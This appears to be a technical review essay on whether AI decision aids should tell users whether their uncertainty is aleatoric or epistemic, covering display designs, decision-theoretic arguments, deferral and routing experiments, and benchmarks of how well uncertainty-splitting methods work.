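# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in AI displays: does telling users the source help them?

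## The two kinds of uncertainty and how a display can report them

Machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the system's knowledge. An AI system that advises people can show them a single figure for the uncertainty of its prediction, or it can also show which kind of uncertainty the figure reflects. Few experiments have directly tested whether people make better decisions with that extra information, and the question remains open.

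An AI system might value a house at 300,000 dollars and give a range of 220,000 to 380,000. The range may be this wide because the system has records of thousands of similar houses that sold at very different prices, or because it has records of hardly any similar houses and relies on poor comparisons. A buyer who sees only the range cannot tell which. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Balancing the Unknown*, which reports two experiments on AI advice about house prices. Their example is an estate agent who knows rural homes and gives a vague price for a luxury home in the city. Her vagueness may come from the city market or from her inexperience with it.

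Aleatoric uncertainty (psychologists usually write "aleatory") comes from randomness or ambiguity that more examples of the same kind would not remove. If similar houses sell at very different prices, another thousand sales would give a better estimate of the spread in prices but would not narrow it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when the records contain few similar houses, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Most real predictions have some of each, and the two combine to give the total uncertainty.

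*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions with the same possible answers. Will this coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer both times, but they could look up the answer to only the second question.

They also show why a single probability can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Let α be a coin's chance of landing heads. For someone who knows the coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. For someone who knows nothing about the coin and treats every value of α from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability of heads is the average value of α, ∫₀¹ α dα, which is also 1/2. Their probabilities differ only after they see evidence. After eight heads in ten tosses, the person who knew the coin was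 fair still gives 1/2 for the next toss, while the person who knew nothing about it gives 3/4.

### Why the line depends on the available variables

Holstein and colleagues described each house to their participants by four variables: bedrooms, bathrooms, living space and the median household income of the area. Suppose that, among houses that match on all four, half need a new roof and sell for about 240,000, while the other half have a sound roof and sell for about 360,000. With only those four variables, a system's best prediction is 300,000, which will be wrong by about 60,000 every time, however many sales it learns from. The difference is random as far as that system can tell, but it could learn to predict it if the records included the state of the roof.

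Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a model with more variables is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls. In the example, the extra variable leaves the system with only half as many comparable sales for each type of house. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, recommends collecting more examples to lower epistemic uncertainty and measuring more variables per example to lower aleatoric uncertainty.

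The rule about variables holds only on average, and a relevant variable can make a particular outcome harder to predict. *JUCAL* gives the example of a 1,000-square-foot apartment on sale for 10 million dollars, which, judging by those facts alone, will almost certainly not sell. Learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse may move the chance of a sale towards one half.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome Y among cases with the same recorded variables x, and counts all remaining uncertainty as epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on which variables are recorded. For example, all the uncertainty about a fair die roll is aleatoric when nothing is measured, but no aleatoric uncertainty remains when every relevant physical quantity is measured, because those quantities determine the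 result.

In engineering, *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) makes the distinction depend on the modeller. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise treat the two kinds as relative to a context. The literature defines both terms in conflicting ways, as *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* documents, so researchers still dispute whether the distinction is coherent.

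In a display, "random" therefore means "random given the variables this system has". A buyer who has stood in the attic may already know about the roof, which would make the price less random for her than the label suggests.

### Six ways to display uncertainty

Designers have at least six options. For the house, the wording might run as follows.

| Display | Example of the wording |
|---|---|
| Total figure | "Estimated price: 300,000. Likely range: 220,000 to 380,000." |
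| Source label | "The range is wide because similar houses sell at very different prices." Or: "The range is wide because the system has data on few similar houses." |
| Decomposed display | "Uncertainty from price variation: high. Uncertainty from missing knowledge: very low." |
| Unfamiliar-input warning | "Caution: this house is larger than almost every house in the training data." |
| List of competing options | "About 240,000 if the roof needs replacing (50%). About 360,000 if it does not (50%)." |
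| Abstention | "No estimate for this house. The available sale records are below." |

A display can report total uncertainty as a range or a confidence percentage. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave nurses and shift planners forecasts of care demand and staff absences with 95% prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the actual value 95 times in 100. The participants often misread the intervals. The baseline for judging a source label is therefore a format that many users do not fully understand. Adding the label may confuse them further, or it may give them a reason that is easier to grasp than an interval.

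A source label uses words or a symbol to show the kind of uncertainty. The technical terms mean little to most people, so Holstein and colleagues replaced "aleatoric" with "data uncertainty" and "epistemic" with "knowledge uncertainty", and explained the terms before the task began. The explanation was probably necessary because "data uncertainty" could easily suggest a shortage of data, which is a cause of epistemic uncertainty.

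A decomposed display shows a separate level for each kind of uncertainty, so it needs two measurements. To produce them, Holstein and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both an average price for a house and a spread around it. They ran the network 25 times for each house, switching off a random set of its units in each run. They used the average of the 25 spreads as the aleatoric part and the scatter among the 25 average prices as the epistemic part. If every run gives an average price of roughly 300,000 with a spread of 60,000, the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. If each run gives a narrow spread but the average prices range from 220,000 to 380,000, the uncertainty is mostly epistemic. In their model, the epistemic part was usually larger for rare combinations, such as small houses in rich areas, while the aleatoric part varied less from house to house.

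Holstein and colleagues displayed the amounts as four words: very low, low, high and very high. They set the cut-offs at the quartiles within each kind, so "very high" knowledge uncertainty means very high compared with the knowledge uncertainty of other houses. Readers who use the words to compare the two kinds might be misled, because in principle "very high" knowledge uncertainty can account for less of the price range than "low" data uncertainty.

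An unfamiliar-input warning describes the case rather than the prediction. It appears when a case is unlike those in the model's training data. Machine-learning researchers call such a case "out-of-distribution". *Warnings and Endorsements* describes a warning that appears when the values of a case's variables are outliers. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed physicians mock-ups of a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with an alert for images that appeared to come from children. Such a warning only partly identifies the source of uncertainty, because it points to one cause of epistemic uncertainty, usually without an amount, and its absence doesn't indicate how random the outcome is.

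A display can list several competing options instead of giving a single recommendation. Machine-learning researchers have studied a version of this called "prediction sets", and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that these can serve as advice to experts. In *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the list is a summary of possible drugs with a confidence value for each.

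That work, a survey of clinicians about AI systems that prescribe medicines, has ready wording for both kinds of uncertainty that avoids the technical terms. In the ambiguous case, the AI is not confident because several drugs are clinically defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour one. In the unfamiliar case, it is not confident because its training data rarely include patients with this profile. LaRocco and colleagues argue that a list of the options suits the ambiguous case, since the options rest on real evidence. For the unfamiliar case they argue for abstention, in which the AI withholds its recommendation and the clinician sees only the patient's clinical data. They worry that a clinician might otherwise follow a suggestion that has no validated basis.

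However, the format alone does not identify the source of the uncertainty. A system with too little data can also produce a long list of options, and a system can abstain from a case that is a toss-up. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gives language models an explicit option to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions, but a model that picks it gives no reason. A designer who wants users to know the reason has to state it in words.

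### Reliance, deferral and the weight of advice

Experiments on these displays mostly measure *reliance*, or how far a person's decision follows the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right. A stricter standard, *appropriate reliance*, means following advice when it is right or better than one's own judgment, and rejecting it otherwise.

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can measure both parts of that standard. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which the AI's prediction was correct on six items and incorrect on four. The experiment measured how often participants agreed with the correct predictions and, separately, how well they recovered from the incorrect ones. A participant who copies every prediction gets a perfect score for agreement and zero for recovery, while one who ignores the AI may recover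 often but also reject much of its correct advice.

*Deferral* means passing a decision to another judge. A person can defer to an AI, as when a buyer lets it set her offer, and an AI system can defer to a person, as when it sends its uncertain cases to a human expert. The system can defer to a person without abstaining. In a fact-checking experiment, the best policy that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found automates the cases in which the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people, who still see the AI's prediction.

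For numerical estimates such as prices, the usual measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*. The participant makes a first estimate alone, sees the advice, and may then revise the estimate.

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the buyer first guesses 200,000, sees the AI's estimate of 300,000 and changes her guess to 260,000. She has moved 60,000 of the 100,000 between her first guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

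The formula does not include the true price, so the weight measures reliance, not the quality of the decision. If the house is worth 300,000, the buyer's revision cut her error from 100,000 to 40,000. If it is worth 200,000, her first guess was right and the same revision created an error of 60,000. A display that lowers the average weight may therefore have made people more careful with bad advice or put them off good advice, and researchers cannot tell which from the weight alone. To learn whether people decided better, they have to compare the revised estimates with the true prices.

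The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. When the advice is a range, there is no single value to put in the formula, so Holstein and colleagues used the midpoint. They also dropped decisions with a weight below 0 or above 1.2. An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the other half ignored it.

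Physicians who tried the pneumonia mock-ups disagreed about the alert for children's X-rays, which appeared beside the AI's confidence. One had no use for the alert: "The confidence really says everything that I need to know." Another found it useful to learn that the model had little experience with children. For any display that reports more than the total uncertainty, the question is what knowing the source lets a user do that the total alone does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source may be irrelevant to anyone who must decide at once, but they expect it to matter when the decision-maker can refuse, wait, or act to reduce the uncertainty first.

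## Theory: when the source of uncertainty should change a decision

Decision theory supports both parts of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's view. The source of uncertainty can matter to a person who is able to do something else before acting, but not to one who must act immediately on the AI's forecast alone.

### The argument against source labels

In the coin example, one person knows that the coin is fair and the other knows nothing about it. Suppose each can take a bet that wins 10 dollars on heads and loses 10 dollars on tails. Both give heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet is worth nothing on average to either of them, even though they are unsure for different reasons.

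The general version uses a loss ℓ(a, z), the cost of taking action a when the outcome is z. If p(z) is the probability of each outcome, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, Σ p(z) ℓ(a, z). In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define the uncertainty of a forecast as the expected loss of this best action. With squared error as the loss, this is the variance. Both the best action and its expected loss depend only on p(z). The paper does not discuss displays, but it seems clear from this that a source label cannot improve a user's choice if she already has the right probabilities and can only act on them.

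Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and a user who reads "the system has data on few similar houses" might distrust the range itself. That could be sensible, but then the label is compensating for a bad forecast. Showing a wide enough range would also fix the problem, and the user would not have to work out how much to widen it.

### Options that make the source useful

If each person could watch one toss before choosing a side, the toss would be worthless to the person who knows that the coin is fair. For the person who knows nothing about the coin, one head raises the probability of another to 2/3. If he bets on whichever side came up, he wins 10 dollars two times in three and otherwise loses 10 dollars, an average gain of about 3.33 dollars. Only he should pay to watch the toss before betting, even though both people began with the same forecast.

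The value of information is the expected loss of acting now minus the average expected loss of acting after the information arrives. Bickford Smith and colleagues use the same idea to divide uncertainty into a reducible part, which new data would remove on average, and an irreducible part. The division depends on which data someone can collect. They advise practitioners to estimate the reduction from a realistic amount of new data and rely less on the theoretical division, which assumes infinite data.

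This is a problem for a label with only two values. In the roof example, where half the houses sell for 240,000 dollars and half for 360,000, the label "random" is correct for a system with no record of the roof. Suppose the seller wants 300,000 dollars and an inspector charges 500 to check the roof. Without an inspection, the buyer gains nothing on average. With one, she buys only if the roof is sound and gains 60,000 dollars half the time, so the inspection is worth 30,000 dollars before the fee. If she took "random" to mean that there was nothing to find out, she would skip the inspection and miss an average gain of 29,500 dollars.

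*CURE-AI*, a conceptual framework for clinical AI, tries to avoid this mistake by checking whether the inputs are complete. When epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold and some inputs are missing, the system requests them. It suppresses further testing and tells the clinician that the uncertainty is beyond control when aleatoric uncertainty is above its own threshold, the inputs are complete, and the explanation for the prediction is stable. The check would catch a blood test that nobody had ordered, but not a useful test that had never been one of the model's inputs.

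*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, points out that passing a decision to someone else is most useful before the system commits to an action. A label showing the source of uncertainty therefore loses most of its value if it appears after an irreversible step.

Knowing the source can also help developers correct the model. If they can label a few hundred more cases, they should choose those that would teach the model most, which excludes cases where the outcome is purely random. A standard score for choosing them, called BALD, takes the total uncertainty of a prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty that remains within each plausible version of the model. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing cases by BALD worked better than choosing them by total uncertainty, even though BALD was the worse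 estimate of how far uncertainty would fall in the long run. This benefits the developer, but the person reading the display usually has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or ask someone else.

### A worked example: when to ask a person

Suppose an error loses 100 points and asking a person loses 10. Half the cases have partly random outcomes, and the other half are unfamiliar to the AI. The AI is right 60% of the time in both. The person is right 62% of the time in the random cases, where there is little more to know, and 85% of the time in the unfamiliar ones.

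| Cases | Keep the AI's answer | Ask the person | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 38 + 10 = 48 | Keep |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Ask |
| Average of the two | 40 | 36.5 | 32.5 (ask only in unfamiliar cases) |

A user who sees only "60% confident" cannot tell the two kinds of case apart, so her best policy is to ask every time, at an average cost of 36.5. A perfect source label lowers the cost to 32.5, saving 4 per case.

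Real labels are sometimes wrong. If the label is right with probability q in both kinds of case, the average cost of following it is 48 − 8q in random cases, 40 − 15q in unfamiliar ones, and 44 − 11.5q overall. The overall cost is below 36.5, the average cost of always asking, only when q is above about 0.65. If the label is right half the time, following it costs 38.25 on average, which is worse than ignoring it and always asking. Benchmarks can test whether real systems reach 65%.

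Asking needlessly in a random case adds a loss of 8, while keeping the AI's answer in an unfamiliar case adds 15. A label that catches 90% of unfamiliar cases and 40% of random ones has an expected loss of 35.65, which is better than always asking. If the two percentages are swapped, the expected loss is 37.4, which is worse than always asking, although the label's overall accuracy is still 65%. With these numbers, a designer should lean towards calling doubtful cases unfamiliar.

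The benefit also depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. If they make up only one case in ten, the best policy without a label is never to ask, which gives a loss of 40. A perfect label reduces that loss by just 1.5, and an imperfect one has to be right about 83% of the time before following it is better than never asking.

The label's value also depends on the burden of asking the person, whose advantage is 2 percentage points in random cases and 25 in unfamiliar ones. The user should always ask if the burden is equivalent to 1 point, and never ask if it is equivalent to 30. Even a perfectly accurate label has no value in either situation, because it doesn't change what she does.

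*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from keeping the AI's preferred action after hearing what the person knows. If nothing the person might say would make another action better, the value is zero, however much the consultation would improve the forecast. Suppose a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 1/6, and the AI estimates it at 60%. A radiologist's opinion could improve that estimate by moving it to anywhere between 40% and 80%, but the doctor should treat at every probability in that range.

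### Whether the person knows more than the model

In the worked example, asking is worthwhile in unfamiliar cases only because the person is assumed to do much better there. That assumption can fail, for example when a very rare disease is as unfamiliar to the doctor as to the AI. If the person is right 62% of the time in both kinds of case, asking is never worthwhile, so the label is useless.

The advantage can even be reversed. Suppose the person is right 85% of the time in cases that look random given the AI's information, because she knows something more, and 62% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Even if the label is always correct, a user who asks her only when the AI lacks knowledge has an expected loss of 40 in random cases and 48 in unfamiliar ones. The user's average loss of 44 is worse than that of never asking.

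Research on *learning to defer*, in which a system learns when to pass a case to another judge, makes this comparison explicit. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a pair of models, the second of which costs more to run. The system should defer when

P(second judge is right) − P(first judge is right) > cost of deferring.

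In the worked example, the cost is 10 divided by 100, or 0.10. The difference is 0.02 in random cases, which is below the cost, and 0.25 in unfamiliar ones, which is above it, so the rule gives the same answer as the table. The rule doesn't include either kind of uncertainty, so the source is useful only as a clue to the second judge's advantage.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that the clue is unnecessary if the second judge is equally accurate on every case, because the first model's confidence alone then puts the cases in the right order for deferral. Confidence can fail when the second judge is a specialist who is good at only some cases. It can also fail when some recorded answers are random errors, since no judge could predict them and deferring those cases is wasted effort. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar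 conclusion, that a system should defer an ambiguous case only when the ambiguity favours the expert.

Several models of cooperation between people and AI start from the information available to each. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a shopper knows her own tastes and how urgently she needs an item, while the machine has data on how the price compares with the market. Two purchases that look identical in that data may look quite different to her. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) bases its rules for deferral on cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. An expert who can tell them apart resolves uncertainty that is aleatoric for the algorithm.

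The same distinction affects how far a user should move towards the AI's estimate. Suppose the AI values a house at 300,000 and the buyer's own guess is 240,000. Both have a typical error of 60,000, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If her guess rests on a rough idea of the average price of such houses, she should adopt the estimate of an AI trained on thousands of similar sales (a weight of advice of 1), because it already reflects that average accurately. An AI trained on hardly any may have the average wrong, so she should move only halfway, to 270,000 (a weight of 0.5). If her guess instead rests on what she saw in this house's attic, she should move halfway in both cases. So when people and the AI see the same facts about a house, people should in theory rely more on the AI under "random" than under "unknown", but that difference may disappear when they have private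 knowledge of the house.

Deferral also does not allow moving halfway, because it hands over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates the loss with an artificial task that has two yes-or-no features and four possible answers. The machine sees one feature and the expert sees the other. Neither can always find the answer alone, and even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers does not always give the right one, but combining the features does. This favours displays that let a person add what she knows to the AI's forecast, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

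### What routing experiments have gained

Some recent systems use the source of uncertainty to decide automatically who should handle a case. Their performance is a test of whether this information is useful to a decision-maker that applies it consistently, which people may not do.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, gave a system three options. It could answer with a cheap model, send the case to a stronger judge for a fee α, or abstain at a fixed penalty β. They divided the cheap model's expected loss into an irreducible part, which the stronger judge would suffer too, and a reducible part, which it would avoid. The costs are then:

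- answer: irreducible loss + reducible loss
- send on: irreducible loss + α
- abstain: β

Suppose two cases each have an expected loss of 40. Sending a case on adds α = 10 to its irreducible loss, and abstaining gives a loss of β = 30. In the first case, 35 of the 40 is irreducible, so sending it on would give a loss of 45 and the system should abstain. In the second, only 10 is irreducible, so sending it on would give a loss of 20 and is the best choice. A rule based on total uncertainty would have to treat both cases the same way.

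Abstention here means nobody answers. In medicine it usually means the clinician decides without an AI suggestion, which is closer to sending the case on. That may be why the clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues preferred abstention more often in the unfamiliar case (46.9%) than in the ambiguous one (15.3%).

On synthetic data, routing by the reducible part clearly beat routing by total uncertainty. On three real datasets, one of photographs and two of sentence pairs, the choice between them made little difference once Peale and colleagues had calibrated the model by adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies. In those datasets, cases with high total loss also tended to have high irreducible loss, so separating the two added little useful information for routing.

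This is a fairly weak test of source labels, however. The method grouped cases by predicted answer and confidence and treated all cases in a group alike, but a source label is supposed to separate cases that have the same answer and confidence. Peale and colleagues suspect that either the grouping or the training of the models produced the correlation. They also assumed a judge who is never worse than the model, which rules out situations where a person knows less than the AI.

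*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for AI agents that handle customer requests. These agents can be unsure either of what the customer wants or of the facts. If a customer asks for a "later" flight, only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number itself. The paper's system generates several possible goals for the customer. If the goals imply different actions, it classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric and asks the customer. If the next step is unclear even with the goal fixed, it classifies the uncertainty as epistemic and checks the records.

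The system completed 28.17% of tasks, averaged over a retail and an airline setting, against 23.60% for the best earlier method. Much of that gain has little to do with the source of uncertainty. When Li and colleagues replaced the calculation with a plain instruction to a language model to choose the route, success was 25.75%. The full system completed only about four more of the 115 retail tasks and less than one more of the 50 airline tasks. Training the component that writes the questions mattered more, since success fell to 22.51% with an untrained version. Language models played the customers, so the experiment does not show how real customers would respond.

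The routing rule sends the *aleatoric* cases to the person, the reverse of the worked example, because customers know what they want better than any model does. They may not know their ticket number, though, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that asking users for facts they may not know uses up their patience without resolving anything.

Other studies of deferral are harder to interpret because they measure only how accurate the AI is on the cases it keeps. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared five uncertainty measures with two learned-deferral methods on 101,442 eye photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. The uncertainty measures generally did better, including on images with added noise or blur. Four of the five measured disagreement among versions of a network, a common estimate of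 epistemic uncertainty, and the fifth used plain confidence. The best and worst of the five on the altered images were both disagreement measures, so the results don't show that epistemic estimates are better in general. In *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts*, total uncertainty gave a steadier trade-off between accuracy and the number of cases kept than either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty alone.

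We cannot tell from accuracy on the kept cases which cases a person should see. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that rejecting ambiguous inputs also lowers the error on the rest, so a lower error does not prove that a score detects missing knowledge. In the worked example, the AI is right 60% of the time on both random and unfamiliar cases, so its accuracy on the kept cases stays at 60% whichever kind it sends to a person. But sending a random case loses 8, while sending an unfamiliar one saves 15.

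A better test needs data on the people who receive the cases. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) reports that researchers usually simulate these readers. Shah and colleagues instead used real readings by five radiologists, who looked for five conditions in 500 chest X-rays. They estimated how each radiologist was likely to respond to a case and how much that response would improve the decision, then sent the 10% of cases with the largest expected improvement for review. When a correct decision earned one point and both kinds of error were penalized equally, this gained 0.088 points per case, compared with 0.074 for choosing by total uncertainty and 0.039 for choosing at random. When a false alarm was penalized five times as heavily as a missed disease, no usable method gained more than about 0.003, because the radiologists' opinions rarely changed the best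 action. Their method estimates directly whether a particular person is likely to improve a particular decision, which aleatoric and epistemic labels are meant to hint at, and it does so without using those labels.

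## Benchmark evidence: whether AI systems can tell the two kinds apart

In the worked example, following a source label helped only if the label was right at least about 65% of the time. A real label's accuracy depends on how well the system estimates the two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can observe either kind directly, so the system has to infer both from the behaviour of its own models.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

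The standard method uses an ensemble, which is a group of models that learn the same task. Each one starts from different random weights and receives the training data in different random batches, so the finished models differ slightly. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, uses ten models in its benchmark. For each new case, the system takes these steps:

1. Each model gives a probability for every possible outcome.
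2. The system averages the probabilities, and this average is its forecast.
3. It calculates the entropy of the average forecast, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. For a yes-or-no question, entropy runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50/50). This is the total uncertainty.
4. It calculates the entropy of each model's own forecast and averages the results. This is the aleatoric part.
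5. It subtracts the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder measures how much the models disagree, and it is the epistemic part.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why the fourth step counts as aleatoric. A single model gives exact probabilities that don't account for the possibility that it is the wrong model. If that model were the true one, the only remaining uncertainty would be the randomness it predicts. Since nobody knows which model is true, the method averages this uncertainty over all the models.

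Suppose two models each estimate the chance that a house will sell this month. Their estimates average 50% in every row below, so a display showing only total uncertainty would look the same for each row.

| First model | Second model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, both models give the sale even odds. In the last row, they give opposite answers with certainty, so one must be wrong, and more data should reveal which.

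Training ten large networks takes a lot of computation, so many systems approximate an ensemble with a single network. Holstein and colleagues' house-price model used *dropout*, which switches off random units in each run. A *Laplace approximation* trains one network and then samples slightly altered versions of its weights. Other methods measure how far a case lies from the training data instead of comparing models.

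### Ignorance that looks like randomness

Strangely, the formula classes most of the uncertainty as aleatoric for the person in the coin example who knows nothing about the coin. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) calculate the split as 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic. A display that named the larger part would tell this person, who has never seen the coin tossed, that the uncertainty came from randomness.

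The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 for a person who believes that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Yet this person has ruled out every other possibility, and so knows more about the coin than someone who has ruled out none. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

One toss would tell the second person everything about the coin (a value of 1) and the first person rather little (0.28). But a user who reads "missing knowledge" probably wants to know how much anyone could still find out, and a few thousand tosses would teach both people the coin's true chance of heads.

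Adding the two parts together also causes a problem. On a yes-or-no question the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the aleatoric part reaches 1 bit, the epistemic part must be 0, however little data the system has. A system that starts out completely ignorant should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be 0, even when the outcome is random.

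### Why the aleatoric estimate fails on unfamiliar inputs

Each model learns from its training cases how much outcomes vary. For a case unlike any of those, it has to extrapolate, and the result may depend more on the type of model than on the case. The aleatoric estimate is low if the models extrapolate to confident answers and high if their predictions all move towards 50%.

The second possibility can make a source label misleading. Suppose the models have learned only from suburban houses, and someone asks for the chance that a castle will sell this month. Half of the models give 45% and the other half 55%. The aleatoric part is then about 0.99 bits and the epistemic part about 0.01, so the label would be "random" even though the system has no data on castles. Disagreement between models reveals missing knowledge only if they extrapolate very differently.

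Wimmer and colleagues tested whether networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones could separate the two kinds of uncertainty. When they showed the networks irregular polygons, total uncertainty rose, as it should. The Laplace approximation put almost all of the rise in the epistemic part, but the ensemble raised both the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Users of the two systems could therefore have seen different explanations for the uncertainty about the same unfamiliar shape.

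A shortage of training data causes a similar problem. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. The randomness in the task stayed the same throughout, so the aleatoric estimate should have too, but in three of four comparisons it started high and fell as the data grew. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a similar experiment in which the estimate also wrongly changed, but rose with more data. The difference may be because they trained for longer on the smaller samples. A network that has barely learned gives vague forecasts, while one that has memorised a few examples gives confident ones.

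### Whether the two estimates move separately

Showing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately is useful only if the two estimates can differ. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how similarly the two estimates rank photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the twelve methods that split their uncertainty with the entropy formula, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, eleven of the twelve were at 0.93 or higher, which means a display with both estimates would show nearly the same information twice.

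Some of this correlation may be real. If ambiguous photographs are also rare in the training data, both kinds of uncertainty should be high for them, and de Jong and colleagues argue that good estimates would then have to correlate. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this and estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45. That figure relies on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so it is not decisive. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's total uncertainty with a *Mahalanobis* score, which measures distance from the training data. So separate estimates are possible on the same photographs, and most of the correlation seems to come from the formula and the models.

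De Jong and colleagues prefer to change one kind of uncertainty at a time. They shrink the training set to increase epistemic uncertainty, and swap labels at random to increase aleatoric uncertainty. They measure the size of each change by how much accuracy falls. A good epistemic estimate should rise with the first change and stay the same with the second, and a good aleatoric estimate should do the opposite.

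An ensemble that de Jong and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet passed half of this test. Its epistemic estimate correlated at about 0.97 with missing knowledge and 0.015 with added randomness. Its aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.999 with added randomness, but also at 0.947 in absolute value with missing knowledge. The "random" label is therefore the less dependable of the two. These results describe averages over a dataset, while a display has to label individual cases, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on the averages may not carry over to them.

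The result was much worse when they started with a pretrained network, as developers often do to save time, and adapted three copies of it to CIFAR-10. The copies made such similar predictions that the epistemic estimates were tiny, and both unwanted correlations were above 0.9. But pretraining cannot fully explain the overlap that Mucsányi and colleagues found. According to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 models in that benchmark were trained from scratch, and their correlations were even higher than those of the pretrained ImageNet models.

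Researchers call the near-disappearance of the epistemic part *epistemic collapse*, and it can also occur as networks get larger. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) describes how total uncertainty then almost equals the aleatoric part. A display that named the larger part would show "random" for nearly every case. Designers can avoid this by ranking epistemic scores only against each other, as Holstein and colleagues did with their quartiles, but a quarter of cases will then be labelled "very high" even if the models hardly disagree about any of them.

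In the same study, Christensen and colleagues tested 19 combinations of methods for outlining tumours or other structures in medical images. For most combinations and tasks, the estimate that theory favours did better, with the epistemic estimate better at detecting altered images and the aleatoric estimate better at matching disagreement among doctors. Ensembles of five networks separated the two kinds of uncertainty most clearly.

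### How closely the estimates match the truth

Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can change separately and still both be wrong. Checking them requires knowing the true amount of each kind, which real data do not provide. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the real inputs from 13 data tables but generated the outcomes from known functions with known noise, so they could calculate the correct values and compare the estimates from 17 methods with them. This benchmark is the closest to predicting house prices because the methods predicted numbers from a few recorded variables.

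Depending on the method, the estimates' rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The best epistemic estimates were therefore fairly informative and the worst almost useless. Overlap between the two estimates was a smaller problem here than on photographs. The true amounts of the two kinds had a correlation of 0.42, if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of functions that fit the data. For all but one of the methods with reported results, the correlation between the estimates exceeded that figure by 0.15 or less.

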